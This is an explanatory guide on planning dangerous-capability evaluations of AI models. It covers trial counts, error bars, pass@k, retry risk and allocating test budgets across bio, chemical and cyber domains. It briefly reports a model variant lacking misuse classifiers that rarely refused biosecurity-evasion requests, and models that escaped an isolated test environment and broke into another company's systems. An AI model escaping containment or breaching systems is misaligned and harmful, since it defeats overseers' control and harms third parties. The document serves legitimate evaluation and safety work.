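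OpenAI already rates Astra Critical for cyber, the top of its scale, so a harder cyber test can't raise the rating of Astra's successor. A government could still use the test to see how much stronger the new model is, and OpenAI could use it to learn which attacks its safeguards must stop.

When a capability test is unlikely to change a decision, evaluators can spend their time testing safeguards instead. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how much this can achieve in a short time. SecureBio received access on Monday, October 26, and delivered preliminary findings that Friday. It found no distinct step up in biological ability. Its most consequential finding was that an early variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading biosecurity screening, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused more often. The early variant was running without the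 separate classifiers that normally check for biological misuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the test.

SecureBio had found that one of two layers of protection was missing. The variants with full production safeguards had always refused those requests, so the finding didn't show that ordinary users could get dangerous help. The missing layer still matters because attackers look for ways around the other one.

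Evaluators can use the same rule to value safeguard testing. As an illustration, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the test finds a serious flaw that the developer would fix, and that leaving the flaw in place would cause a loss of 100. The test is then worth 10, more than any capability test in the table. Biological weapons would move from last place to first, but evaluators would be testing the model's safeguards instead of its capabilities. The test has that value only if it happens early enough for the developer to fix the flaw. SecureBio's preliminary findings came 18 days before the public release.

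### Sharing the work with other evaluators

The scores also change when someone else has already tested the model. Suppose the developer ran a cyber test that catches 80 percent of models over the threshold and has no false positives, and the model passed. The chance that it is over the threshold drops from 30 percent to about 8 percent (0.06 / 0.76). A second test that catches everything the first one missed now scores about 1.6 instead of 6, so manipulation, at 4, now ranks first.

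That calculation holds only if the second test differs from the first. If outside evaluators run the developer's questions through the developer's scaffold, they will probably miss the same abilities, so a matching result adds little evidence. They learn more from new tasks, better tools or another kind of test.

OpenAI's own results give two reasons to repeat a developer's tests. In a protein-binding test that the company has since retired, some interim versions of a model learned from the name of a software setting that each problem had exactly one right answer. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of known software vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of them in training. The company made its own version with more recent vulnerabilities. Outside evaluators with private tasks could check the results more reliably.

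Repeating a test is most valuable when the first result was close to the threshold, when it favored release, or when the evaluators have found a flaw in the method. There is seldom a need to repeat a test when a developer has found that its own model is over a threshold, because that finding already triggers the safeguards.

Evaluators should also consider what they are unusually good at. The AI Security Institute chooses domains mainly by their potential for harm, but it also favors those where government has special expertise and where it won't duplicate other people's work. Detailed threat models often depend on sensitive information about attackers, which a state body can get more easily than a nonprofit. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had SecureBio test the model's biology capabilities and the security company Irregular test its cyber capabilities. A third team with general skills would probably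 have added more by testing a different domain.

Specialists can't easily move between domains. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that since staff cuts at the Pentagon's test office, the remaining officers have had to cover more weapons, often outside their own fields, and that they described gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. If an AI evaluation team assigns its top-ranked domain to whoever is free, the resulting test may look complete but miss the danger.

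Some tests also need facilities that a small team lacks. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal cyber evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A team that can't contain a model that capable should leave the most realistic cyber tests to a team that can, even if cyber has the highest score.

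### Guessed probabilities and rare catastrophes

The numbers in the table are only as good as the judgment behind them, and nobody knows whether the chance of crossing the chemical threshold is 2 percent or 8 percent. But evaluators who refuse to write down probabilities still have to decide where to spend their first week, so they end up relying on guesses that nobody else can check.

Evaluators can improve their guesses by looking at how far the previous model was from the cutoff, how quickly scores have been rising, and what the developer's early results show. In its test planning guidance, DOT&E (2017) recommends always using earlier data to help choose which conditions to test. It also warns against prior assumptions so strong that new data could hardly change them, and asks testers to check how much their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

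In the four-domain example, that check is easy to do by hand. Cyber ranks above manipulation as long as its probability is above 20 percent, because 0.2 × 20 = 4. It ranks above chemical weapons as long as the chemical probability is below 6 percent. If the experts' estimates for cyber run from 25 to 40 percent, cyber stays above manipulation across the whole range. If their estimates for chemical weapons run from 1 to 10 percent, the value of the chemical test runs from 1 to 10, and the domain could rank anywhere from third to first. The team should then work on narrowing the chemical estimate rather than argue about the cyber one, either by asking another chemist or by running a quick test, and update the ranking with the result.

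The losses are also guesses, and probably less accurate ones. A chemical loss of 300 instead of 100 would bring that domain level with cyber. Evaluators need to agree roughly on how many times worse one outcome is than another, though not on what one unit of harm means, and people can differ on these ratios by a factor of ten.

The more serious objection is that the method neglects rare catastrophes. This happens when the people who supply the numbers cap the loss at something that feels reasonable or round a small probability down to zero. The rule itself does count rare catastrophes. With a loss of 1,000, the chemical test would be worth 20 and come first by a wide margin. Once a team drops a domain, it also collects no data that could prove the estimate wrong. If it puts the chance at 2 percent and doesn't test, it will have no better basis for the number when the next model arrives.

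Evaluators can guard against this by doing a minimum amount of work on every domain with potentially catastrophic consequences, whatever its score. The Pentagon's grid did this by assigning Level II to severe failures whose likelihood testers considered negligible. For an AI model, the equivalent would be at least one independent test with reasonable elicitation, plus a review of the developer's results. In the example, chemical weapons would get that minimum despite their low score, and the minimum for the biological domain could go to testing safeguards.

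Each day spent on the minimum testing is taken from the domains where testing looks most valuable. If evaluators extend the minimum to every harm anyone can name, they will have little time left to follow up the most likely dangers. But a developer that knows which domains outsiders always skip would have less reason to test them carefully itself, and the scores leave this out. Auditors found a similar risk in weapons testing. In February 2026 the Pentagon's test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons, and its officers told the auditors that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. Military Times notes that the auditors found no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

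## How many tasks and repeated attempts a test needs

The number of tasks in a test, and of attempts at each task, depends on what evaluators want to show. One clear success may be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but it takes far more attempts to show that the model can't do it, or that it is no better than the previous model.

### Confidence, power and the smallest difference worth detecting

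Models give different answers to the same task on different attempts, so every score depends partly on luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running three models in two scaffolds on 500 ordinary coding tasks, ten times for each setup. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores varied even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from the model's answers. If an evaluator runs each model only once, a 3-point rise may be due entirely to chance.

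To decide how large a test must be, evaluators choose three numbers. The first is the false alarm rate, which is the probability of reporting a difference when none exists. A test with a 10 percent false alarm rate has 90 percent confidence. The second is power, the probability of detecting a difference that does exist, which equals one minus the miss rate. The third is the smallest difference worth detecting, which should be the smallest that would change a decision. If the budget has already fixed the number of trials, evaluators can work backwards to the smallest difference they could detect, then decide whether the test is worth running.

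Researchers often don't calculate how many trials a test needs, or do so too late. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioral experiments, gave one measure six trials when it needed about fifty to detect a 68 percent preference against a chance level of 50 percent. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested whether AI agents can persuade or coerce one another. Its power analysis found that 40 repeats of a single combination of models, technique and environment couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than 40 points. Because there were 216 such combinations, the researchers had to set a stricter standard for each to limit false alarms, and they drew their conclusions from larger groups of results instead. Evaluators with 36 scenarios have the same difficulty, because a 10 percent false alarm rate in each would produce three or four false alarms on average for a harmless model.

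### The Longbow Apache calculation

The Army worked through these choices for the mock battles in which it compared the Longbow Apache helicopter with the older Apache. A trial was one opportunity to fire at an enemy. According to the National Research Council, the Army wanted to detect a rise of 10 points in the hit rate, with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of a miss. It assumed that the older helicopter would hit half the time. The number of trials per helicopter is

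n = 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) / d]²

where d = 2 arcsin √0.6 − 2 arcsin √0.5

The calculation has three steps:

1. The z values come from the normal distribution, and each is 1.2816 for an error rate of 10 percent. Their sum is 2.563.
2. In radians, 2 arcsin √0.6 is 1.7722 and 2 arcsin √0.5 is 1.5708, so d is 0.2014.
3. Dividing 2.563 by 0.2014 gives 12.73. The square of that is about 162, and doubling it gives just over 324, which rounds up to 325 trials for each helicopter.

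The formula uses the arcsine because a success rate is noisiest near 50 percent and steadier near 0 or 100. The transformation makes the noise roughly equal at every rate, so one formula works for any pair of rates. The doubling accounts for uncertainty in both helicopters' hit rates. An evaluator who compares a model with a fixed cutoff can leave out the doubling and needs about 163 trials.

The same formula, with the same error rates, gives these numbers for other differences:

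| Rise in success rate | Trials for each model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 325 |
| 50% to 70% | 78 |
| 50% to 80% | 32 |
| 5% to 15% | 111 |

Doubling the difference to be detected cuts the number of trials needed to about a quarter. Assuming a 50 percent baseline is cautious, since a 10-point rise is easier to detect from a low baseline.

The illustrative team whose expert had time to read 180 attempts could detect a rise in success rate from 50 to about 63 percent, if it had 180 attempts by the older model for comparison. That might be enough to notice the improvement from a new generation of model, but not from a modest update.

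The Army treated false alarms and misses as equally bad. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities might consider misses worse, since a miss can put a dangerous model on the market and a false alarm usually leads to more testing. They could accept a false alarm rate of 20 percent to reduce the miss rate to 5 percent. That takes 305 trials, slightly fewer than the Army's plan.

When the budget won't cover the calculated number of trials, the program manager, the service's test agency and DOT&E negotiate, and the test usually ends up substantially smaller. The council preferred to weigh the cost of more trials against the consequences of the wrong decisions they would prevent. It also showed that a small test can certify little. If a system must demonstrate 81 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence in 50 trials, its true reliability has to be 88.5 percent for it to have a 79 percent chance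 of passing.

The Longbow formula assumes that trials are independent and that one overall average is the right thing to measure, but an average can hide a scenario where the system behaves very differently. The formula also fixes the number of trials in advance, whereas a test that can stop early usually needs fewer.

### Error bars for small tests

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the basic statistics for language model tests. The standard error of a pass-or-fail score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. A 95 percent confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. To compare two models, Miller recommends giving both the same questions and analyzing the difference on each one. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation cancels out. In Miller's example, the two models'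 scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing reduces the variance by a third. Even with pairing, the evaluator needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false alarm rate.

Few dangerous capability tests have 969 tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the usual 95 percent confidence interval contained the true success rate. With 100 questions, it did so 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The method fails completely when a model solves no tasks, because the calculated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point.

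Better formulas exist and cost nothing extra. These are the 95 percent intervals for a model that fails all ten attempts:

| Method | Interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.2% to 28% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 31% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. An evaluator who mainly worries about understating a danger may not mind the extra width.

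### When the model never succeeds

After a run of failures, evaluators mostly care how high the success rate could still be. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
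|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. The bound for ten failures is lower than the exact interval's upper limit of 31 percent because the bound puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on the upper side.

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time can still fail all ten attempts at a task. Reporting that the model cannot do the task would greatly overstate what the test found. The upper bound on the model's success rate also applies only to the tasks and elicitation used in the test.

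### Attackers who try again

A model with a low success rate may still be dangerous if an attacker can retry. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt. An evaluator who tries ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing only failures (0.98¹⁰), but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

Even 59 failures in a row, which sounds like strong evidence, leave open a success rate of 5 percent, and at that rate the attacker's chance over 50 attempts is 92 percent. The number of failures an evaluator needs to see follows from the bound:

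n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

To show with 95 percent confidence that an attacker making 50 attempts has less than a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once, an evaluator needs 1,422 attempts without a success. At an illustrative price of $100 an attempt, this would cost more than $142,000 for a single task. Repeated testing alone will rarely rule out success by an attacker with many tries, so evaluators need other evidence, such as how far the model gets before it fails.

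The right number of attempts, k, depends on the threat. Someone attacking a computer system can often automate the attempts and see immediately when one works, so a realistic k could be in the thousands. It could be below ten for someone following a laboratory protocol, who may spend weeks and scarce materials on each attempt and may be unable to tell a success from a failure.

The calculation also assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is often false across a set of tasks. One coding model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4 percent of its tasks on a single attempt and 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts. If every task had carried the same 34.4 percent chance, the model would have solved 88 percent of them within five attempts. But some tasks were nearly impossible for the model and others were easy, with 15.5 percent solved on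 all five attempts. Retries may help by a different amount on dangerous tasks, but an average can hide differences between those tasks too. An average success rate of 2 percent could mean a small chance on every task, or near-certain success on one task in fifty. Retries help greatly in the first case and hardly at all in the second, though an attacker who needs that one task won't have to retry.

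Evaluators should therefore estimate the effect of retries separately for each task and only then take an average. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With c successes in N attempts, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For one success in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50 percent. As Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out, a task with no successes gets an estimate of zero for every k, which doesn't show that its true success rate is zero. The formula also requires k to be no larger than N. Ten attempts can't give a figure for 50 without a further assumption about how the model would do on the other 40.

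### More tasks or more attempts at each

Attempts on the same task are not a substitute for new tasks. A score varies because the test happened to include some tasks rather than others, and because the model happened to do well or badly on each attempt. Repeating attempts reduces only the second kind of variation. For M tasks with K attempts each,

standard error = √[(B + W/K) / M]

where B is the variance between tasks in the model's true success rate, and W is the average variance between attempts at one task. Suppose that B is 0.15, W is 0.10, and the team can afford 200 attempts:

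| Design | Standard error for the wider range of tasks | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 attempt each | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 tasks, 2 attempts each | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 40 tasks, 5 attempts each | 6.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 tasks, 10 attempts each | 8.9 points | 2.2 points |

The middle column applies when the tasks are a sample of the many things an attacker might try. Evaluators who treat every attempt as a new task get error bars that are much too narrow. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points, but counting the 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5 points.

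The last column applies when the tasks are the whole population of interest. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that someone who cares only about a specific set of questions needs to measure only the model's own randomness. B drops out, the standard error becomes √(W/(MK)), and the split between tasks and attempts no longer matters. This formula is right if a developer has set a cutoff on a fixed list of tasks and only needs to know whether the model's true score on that list exceeds it, or if the list contains every step an attacker would need. But if the developer then says the model "can't help with cyberattacks", that claim covers tasks outside the list, so the standard error must include B.

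The illustrative team wanted to run 60 tasks ten times each but has time for only 180 attempts. With the variances above, the full 600 attempts would give a standard error of 5.2 points. Cutting to three attempts on each of the 60 tasks raises it only to 5.5 points, while cutting to 18 tasks with ten attempts each raises it to 9.4.

More attempts make sense when new tasks are expensive. A standard result from survey sampling gives the most economical number of attempts per task:

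K = √[(C/c) × (W/B)]

Here C is the evaluator time needed to add a task, and c is the time needed for one attempt. If an expert needs 16 hours to write and check a task and half an hour to read an attempt, the best number of attempts per task, K, is √(32 × 0.10/0.15), or about five. If the tasks are ready before the access window opens, C includes only the time to set up each task, and one or two attempts per task are usually best.

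Repeated attempts are more useful in a paired comparison, where both models get the same tasks, because the pairing removes part of the variation between tasks. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, raising the attempts per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

These formulas are for estimating an average. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can ever complete one especially dangerous task has to run the model on that task many times. A sensible plan might give most tasks two or three attempts and reserve extra attempts for the few that matter most.

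### When tasks resemble one another

Tasks that share a source partly repeat each other. If a team makes ten cyber tasks by changing the file names and passwords in one, a model that finds the flaw in one will probably find it in all ten. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

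When tasks from the same source produce similar results, they give less information than the same number of independent tasks. Survey statisticians estimate this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ measures how similar the results within a source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would give as much information.

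In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked whether evaluators can predict this loss before they run a test. Scores on 100 math problems, each from a different template, had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time. With a ρ of 0.74, the design effect is 7.7, so those 100 problems provided about as much information as 13 independent ones.

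A pilot on 15 other questions predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. This prediction also accounted for the limited pool of templates, which the simple design effect ignores. The problem was much milder for coding tasks, where 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 random ones. Results from ten earlier AI systems were enough to predict this loss of information for a typical new system. Evaluators could make the same kind of prediction from older models' results before their access to the new model begins.

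Clustering, where groups of questions are related, can change a test's conclusion. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4 percent on OpenAI's 156 troubleshooting questions, against a cutoff of 36.4 percent. If each question is an independent pass or fail, the standard error is 4.0 points and the 95 percent interval runs from 41 to 56 percent, well above the cutoff. But the questions cover only 52 procedures. In the worst case, Astra gets every question about a procedure right or every one wrong. The standard error is then 6.9 points and the interval runs from 35 to 62 percent, which includes the cutoff. The true uncertainty is probably between these two estimates. The cutoff is also uncertain, because it comes from only 12 experts.

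### Borrowing information across tasks

When each group of tasks is small, evaluators can use results from one group to improve their estimates for another. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this from Britain's AI Security Institute. The software fits a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which attempts belong to tasks, tasks to subdomains and subdomains to domains. The model pulls each group's estimate partway toward the average of the others, and pulls it further when the group has little data. The method is designed to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which is common in agent testing. The institute's summary of *HiBayES* reports that solving a single task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens, and that the method coped with tasks that models always or never solved.

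*HiBayES* also gives evaluators a way to discuss results near a threshold. If the threshold is 25 percent, a model that scores 24.9 percent is no safer than one that scores 25.1 percent. A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the true rate is above the threshold, and the developer can decide beforehand what probability is too high.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper, compared four methods and found that hierarchical Bayesian models were the most stable on an agent benchmark. These models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of tasks.

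Borrowing information from other areas pulls down unusually high scores, which can hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a model solves four of five tasks in one area of cybersecurity and averages 20 percent elsewhere. If true success rates usually differ between areas by about 10 points, a simple version of the method estimates the rate in the unusual area at 34 percent instead of 80 percent. The lower estimate is reasonable if the four successes were luck, but they may reflect the capability the evaluators were looking for. Evaluators should read the transcripts of those successes and run more tasks in that area before they accept the lower figure.

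*HiBayES* also suggests that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule needs more caution, because a test with few trials produces a wide interval, which can easily contain a narrow one. If an old model solves 20 of 100 tasks and a new one solves 2 of 10, their Bayesian intervals are roughly 13 to 29 percent and 6 to 52 percent. The models are equivalent by this rule, although the new one might succeed twice as often. A developer that wants to show its new model is no more dangerous should set the largest acceptable increase in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies below it.

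### Partial credit

Pass-or-fail scores discard information. The National Research Council gives the example of a missile test, where how far the missile misses by is usually more informative than the fact that it missed. A cyber task can likewise give points for finding the vulnerable machine, getting into it and reaching the target data. Evaluators can then see progress between a model that fails at the first step and one that fails at the last, even though both score zero on full completion.

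Partial credit can greatly reduce the number of trials. For an average score with standard deviation s and a smallest difference worth detecting of δ, the number per model is

n = 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) × s / δ]²

Suppose a test gives partial credit, with attempts earning between 0 and 100 points and a standard deviation of 20. With the Army's error rates, detecting a rise of 10 points takes 53 trials per model, compared with 325 for a pass-or-fail test starting from 50 percent. Partial credit needs fewer trials here because the scores vary less; pass-or-fail scores near 50 percent have a standard deviation of 50 points. If most attempts earn either almost nothing or full marks, partial credit saves few trials. A 10-point rise in partial credit may also be less important than a 10-point rise in completed attacks.

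The main risk of giving points for each step is that a model's average score can rise, say from 40 to 60, without making an attack any more likely. This can happen when the model gains points on easy early steps that any attacker could manage alone but still fails at the one step that now stops attackers. Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving such steps the most points. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) provides Bayesian intervals for rubrics with any set of weights, but evaluators still have to base the weights on the threat model.

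Average scores can also mix poor attempts with runs that were hardly attempts. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 21 percent of runs on three tasks failed a basic check for a genuine attempt, for instance because the agent had run the wrong specialist model. The paper reports the share of genuine attempts separately from their scores. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should likewise report the share of runs lost to refusals or broken tools separately from the scores of the remaining runs.

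Another language model often awards the points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating statistics directly from such a judge's raw scores. If the judge scores confident but wrong answers too highly, more trials will make the average look more precise without correcting it. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* offers a framework for checking automated graders while answering the main research question. A small team can start by having its expert grade a random sample of attempts without seeing the judge's scores. If the expert and the judge often disagree, the team should switch to pass or fail grading, which usually needs more trials but leaves less to the judge's discretion.

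## Splitting a fixed budget across domains and scenarios

Evaluators who work out how many runs a single test needs usually find that they can't do that many in every domain and scenario. Henry Dubin, technical director of the Army's operational test command, posed the military version of this problem to the National Research Council, which named it Dubin's challenge. A tester can run far fewer tests than there are scenarios, but wants to know both the average performance across all the scenarios and the performance in each one.

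A plan can give a precise estimate of the average success rate but poor estimates for individual scenarios. Suppose a team makes two attempts in each of 36 scenarios, and a single attempt has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for a pass-or-fail result. The average over all 72 attempts has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, but the estimate for any one scenario has a standard error of 35 points and is nearly useless.

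### A rule for the weighted average

The problem is easier when the budget covers at least a few runs in every category, as it usually does when a team divides its time among three or four domains. Survey statisticians have a rule for this case, and the council recommends it as a starting point. Each domain has a weight w, which reflects the same judgments of likelihood and loss that evaluators use to rank the domains. A run there takes c hours, and its result has a standard deviation σ. With n runs in each domain, the variance of the weighted average is

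variance = Σ w²σ²/n

and the total time is Σ cn. One more run in a domain lowers the variance by about w²σ²/n², so each extra hour there lowers it by about w²σ²/(cn²). If an hour does more good in one domain than in another, the team should move hours toward the first. It can't improve the plan any further once an hour does the same good everywhere, which happens when

n is proportional to wσ/√c

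Because of the square root, a domain whose runs take four times as long gets half as many runs, other things being equal, and so uses twice as many hours.

Suppose a team has 240 hours of evaluator time and the developer hasn't already turned on its biological safeguards. Biological weapons have a weight of 0.4, and each test run takes 4 hours because a specialist has to read long answers. Chemical weapons have a weight of 0.2, and each run also takes 4 hours. Cyberattacks have a weight of 0.4, and each run takes 1 hour because software can check most of the result. The standard deviation is 0.5 in all three domains.

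| Domain | wσ/√c | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.10 | 30 | 120 |
| Chemical | 0.05 | 15 | 60 |
| Cyber | 0.20 | 60 | 60 |

The variance is 0.04/30 + 0.01/15 + 0.04/60, or 0.0027. Giving each domain 80 hours instead allows 20, 20 and 80 runs, for a variance of 0.0030, which is only slightly worse. The rule therefore reduces the standard error of the weighted average from 5.5 points to 5.2. The equal split would need 270 hours to do as well, so the rule saves the team 30 hours, or nearly four working days. That saving is worthwhile, but spending two days debating the weights would use up about half of it.

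The formula also treats every hour as interchangeable, but a chemist's hours can't go to cyber tasks. The formula is therefore most useful before the access window, when the team is still deciding which specialists to book, and for dividing one specialist's time among scenarios.

### Standard deviations from a pilot

Evaluators don't know the standard deviations before they test, so the usual approach is to run a few pilot attempts everywhere, estimate the standard deviations, and divide the remaining budget accordingly. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a two-stage version for repeated attempts at benchmark tasks. Evaluators fix in advance how much weight the pilot results will carry in the final estimate, which keeps it unbiased even though those results determine how the later attempts are allocated.

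The rule can allocate runs badly when pilots are small. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of failing three attempts in a row (0.8³). The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns that domain no further runs. *TS-Neyman* (2026) also warns of the opposite error, in which a category looks highly variable by chance and receives too much of the budget. Its method randomly draws a plausible variance for each category, given the results so far, instead of relying on one estimate. A small team can get some of the same protection by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each pilot. Zero successes in three attempts then count as one in five, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

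Evaluators can also use another model to estimate the standard deviations. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model's uncertainty about general-knowledge questions to decide which questions to give a larger model. This again reduced the mean squared error modestly, to about 84 percent of the error from uniform random sampling, which was close to what the method could have achieved with the true standard deviations.

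The rule has a more serious problem when the pilot is accurate. Suppose the pilot correctly shows a success rate of about 5 percent in biology and chemistry and 50 percent in cyber. The standard deviation is 0.22 in the first two domains and 0.5 in the third, so the rule assigns 23 runs to biology, 11 to chemistry and 104 to cyber. This is the best plan for estimating the average, because domains where the model nearly always fails add little noise to it. But it moves runs away from biology and chemistry, where a single success would be most alarming. If the model fails all 11 chemistry runs, its success rate there could still be as high as 24 percent.

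### When one dangerous domain is enough

A weighted average can also hide a dangerous result, since one domain over its threshold is enough for serious harm. In the example, suppose a new model's success rate on chemical tasks jumps from 5 to 55 percent and nothing else changes. The weighted average rises by 10 points, about two standard errors, so a jump that should trigger all the developer's safeguards would look like a borderline result.

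The National Research Council has an alternative for systems that testers judge on several measures at once. For each measure, testers choose a priority weight w and the smallest difference that matters in practice, Δ. They then pick the design that minimizes

Σ w × variance/Δ²

In the council's example, testers expect a missile to hit about 80 percent of the time, and knowing the hit rate to within 5 points is enough for the production decision. The hit rate gets 80 percent of the weight because it is the most important measure. Dividing by Δ² puts measures with different units on one scale, so testers can weigh a more precise hit rate against a more precise failure rate, which is measured in hours.

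If each domain's success rate is a separate measure, the best number of runs is proportional to σ√w/(Δ√c). This rule uses the square root of the weight w, so a low-priority domain loses fewer runs than it does under the rule for the average. Suppose the difference that would matter, Δ, is 10 points in biology and chemistry and 20 points in cyber. The 240 hours then allow about 31 runs in biology, 21 in chemistry and 32 in cyber.

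A more cautious team could minimize the largest error in any domain. If the standard deviations are equal, this means giving every domain about the same number of runs. The table compares the four plans, with standard errors in percentage points.

| Plan | Biological, chemical and cyber runs | Error of the weighted average | Largest error in one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weighted average | 30, 15, 60 | 5.2 | 12.9 |
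| Equal hours | 20, 20, 80 | 5.5 | 11.2 |
| Council's criterion | 31, 21, 32 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| Smallest worst error | 26, 26, 32 | 5.6 | 9.8 |

With either of the last two plans, the team loses very little precision on the average and learns noticeably more about its weakest domain, which is usually a good trade-off for dangerous capability tests.

The council's criterion still doesn't account for where the threshold is. A team doesn't need a precise estimate when a model is far above or below its threshold. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) studies how to use a fixed number of trials to find every option whose average exceeds a cutoff. The paper compares this to an exam, which any number of people can pass, rather than a contest for the top places. Dangerous capability tests are similar, since a model could cross its threshold in every domain or in none.

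For an exam, most of the runs should go to the domains near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 30 percent in every domain, and the model's true rates are 10 percent in biology, 20 percent in chemistry and 60 percent in cyber. Under the plan for the best weighted average, the measured rates have an 83 percent chance of all falling on the correct side of the threshold. If the team instead makes 12 biology, 45 chemistry and 12 cyber runs, which also takes 240 hours, the chance rises to about 91 percent. To divide the runs this way, the team has to know roughly where each rate lies beforehand, and it may find that one domain is so close to the threshold that no number of runs within the budget would show reliably which side it is on.

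Even when a decision depends on an average, the plan with the smallest variance isn't always the quickest way to reach that decision. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers a team that labels a model's answers one at a time until it has enough evidence to decide on an update. In this setting, the variance-minimizing plan can neglect the prompts that most limit how fast the evidence builds up.

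### Linking scenarios with a model

None of these rules solves Dubin's challenge in its original form, where there are more scenarios than tests. A tester who treats scenarios as unrelated learns nothing about the ones left untested. According to the council, the only way forward is to assume that scenarios share features and link them with a statistical model.

The council illustrates this gain with a hypothetical missile. Testers fire it at four distances, from one to four miles, once with obscurants such as smoke and once without, which makes eight scenarios with one shot each. They measure how far each shot misses the target. If they assume nothing about how the scenarios are related, the estimate for each scenario rests on a single shot and has a variance of σ².

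Now suppose smoke adds the same amount to the miss at every distance. The testers need to estimate only five quantities: an overall average, three differences between distances, and one effect of smoke. All eight shots help estimate them, and the variance for each scenario falls to 0.625σ². If the miss also grows linearly with distance, three quantities are enough. The variance is then 0.475σ² at one and four miles and 0.275σ² at two and three miles, where shots at both shorter and longer distances support the estimate. Testers could instead keep the original precision and fire fewer missiles. The council estimates that a drop to 0.475σ² would let them cut the size of a similar test roughly in half.

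The same reasoning applies to the 36 scenarios for an AI model. If the effects of the four domains, three skill levels and three sets of tools simply add up, the expected results depend on only eight quantities. With one run per scenario, the estimates would have an average variance of (8/36)σ², or about 0.22σ², so the standard error would be less than half that of a single run. The team could also leave some scenarios untested and predict their results from the rest.

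The predictions depend on the assumption, which can be badly wrong for AI agents. Suppose a model completes a cyber task 5 percent of the time in a basic setup. Neither better tools nor longer runs help on their own, because the model runs out of time with the first and lacks the tools it needs with the second. With both, it succeeds 65 percent of the time. A team that tests only the first three setups and adds up the effects will predict 5 percent for the fourth.

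Testing all four setups equally helps, but an additive model still smooths the results, estimating 50 percent for the dangerous setup instead of 65, and minus 10 percent for the basic one. The team can at least tell from the impossible negative figure that something is wrong. This is what the council calls specification bias, and extra runs make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

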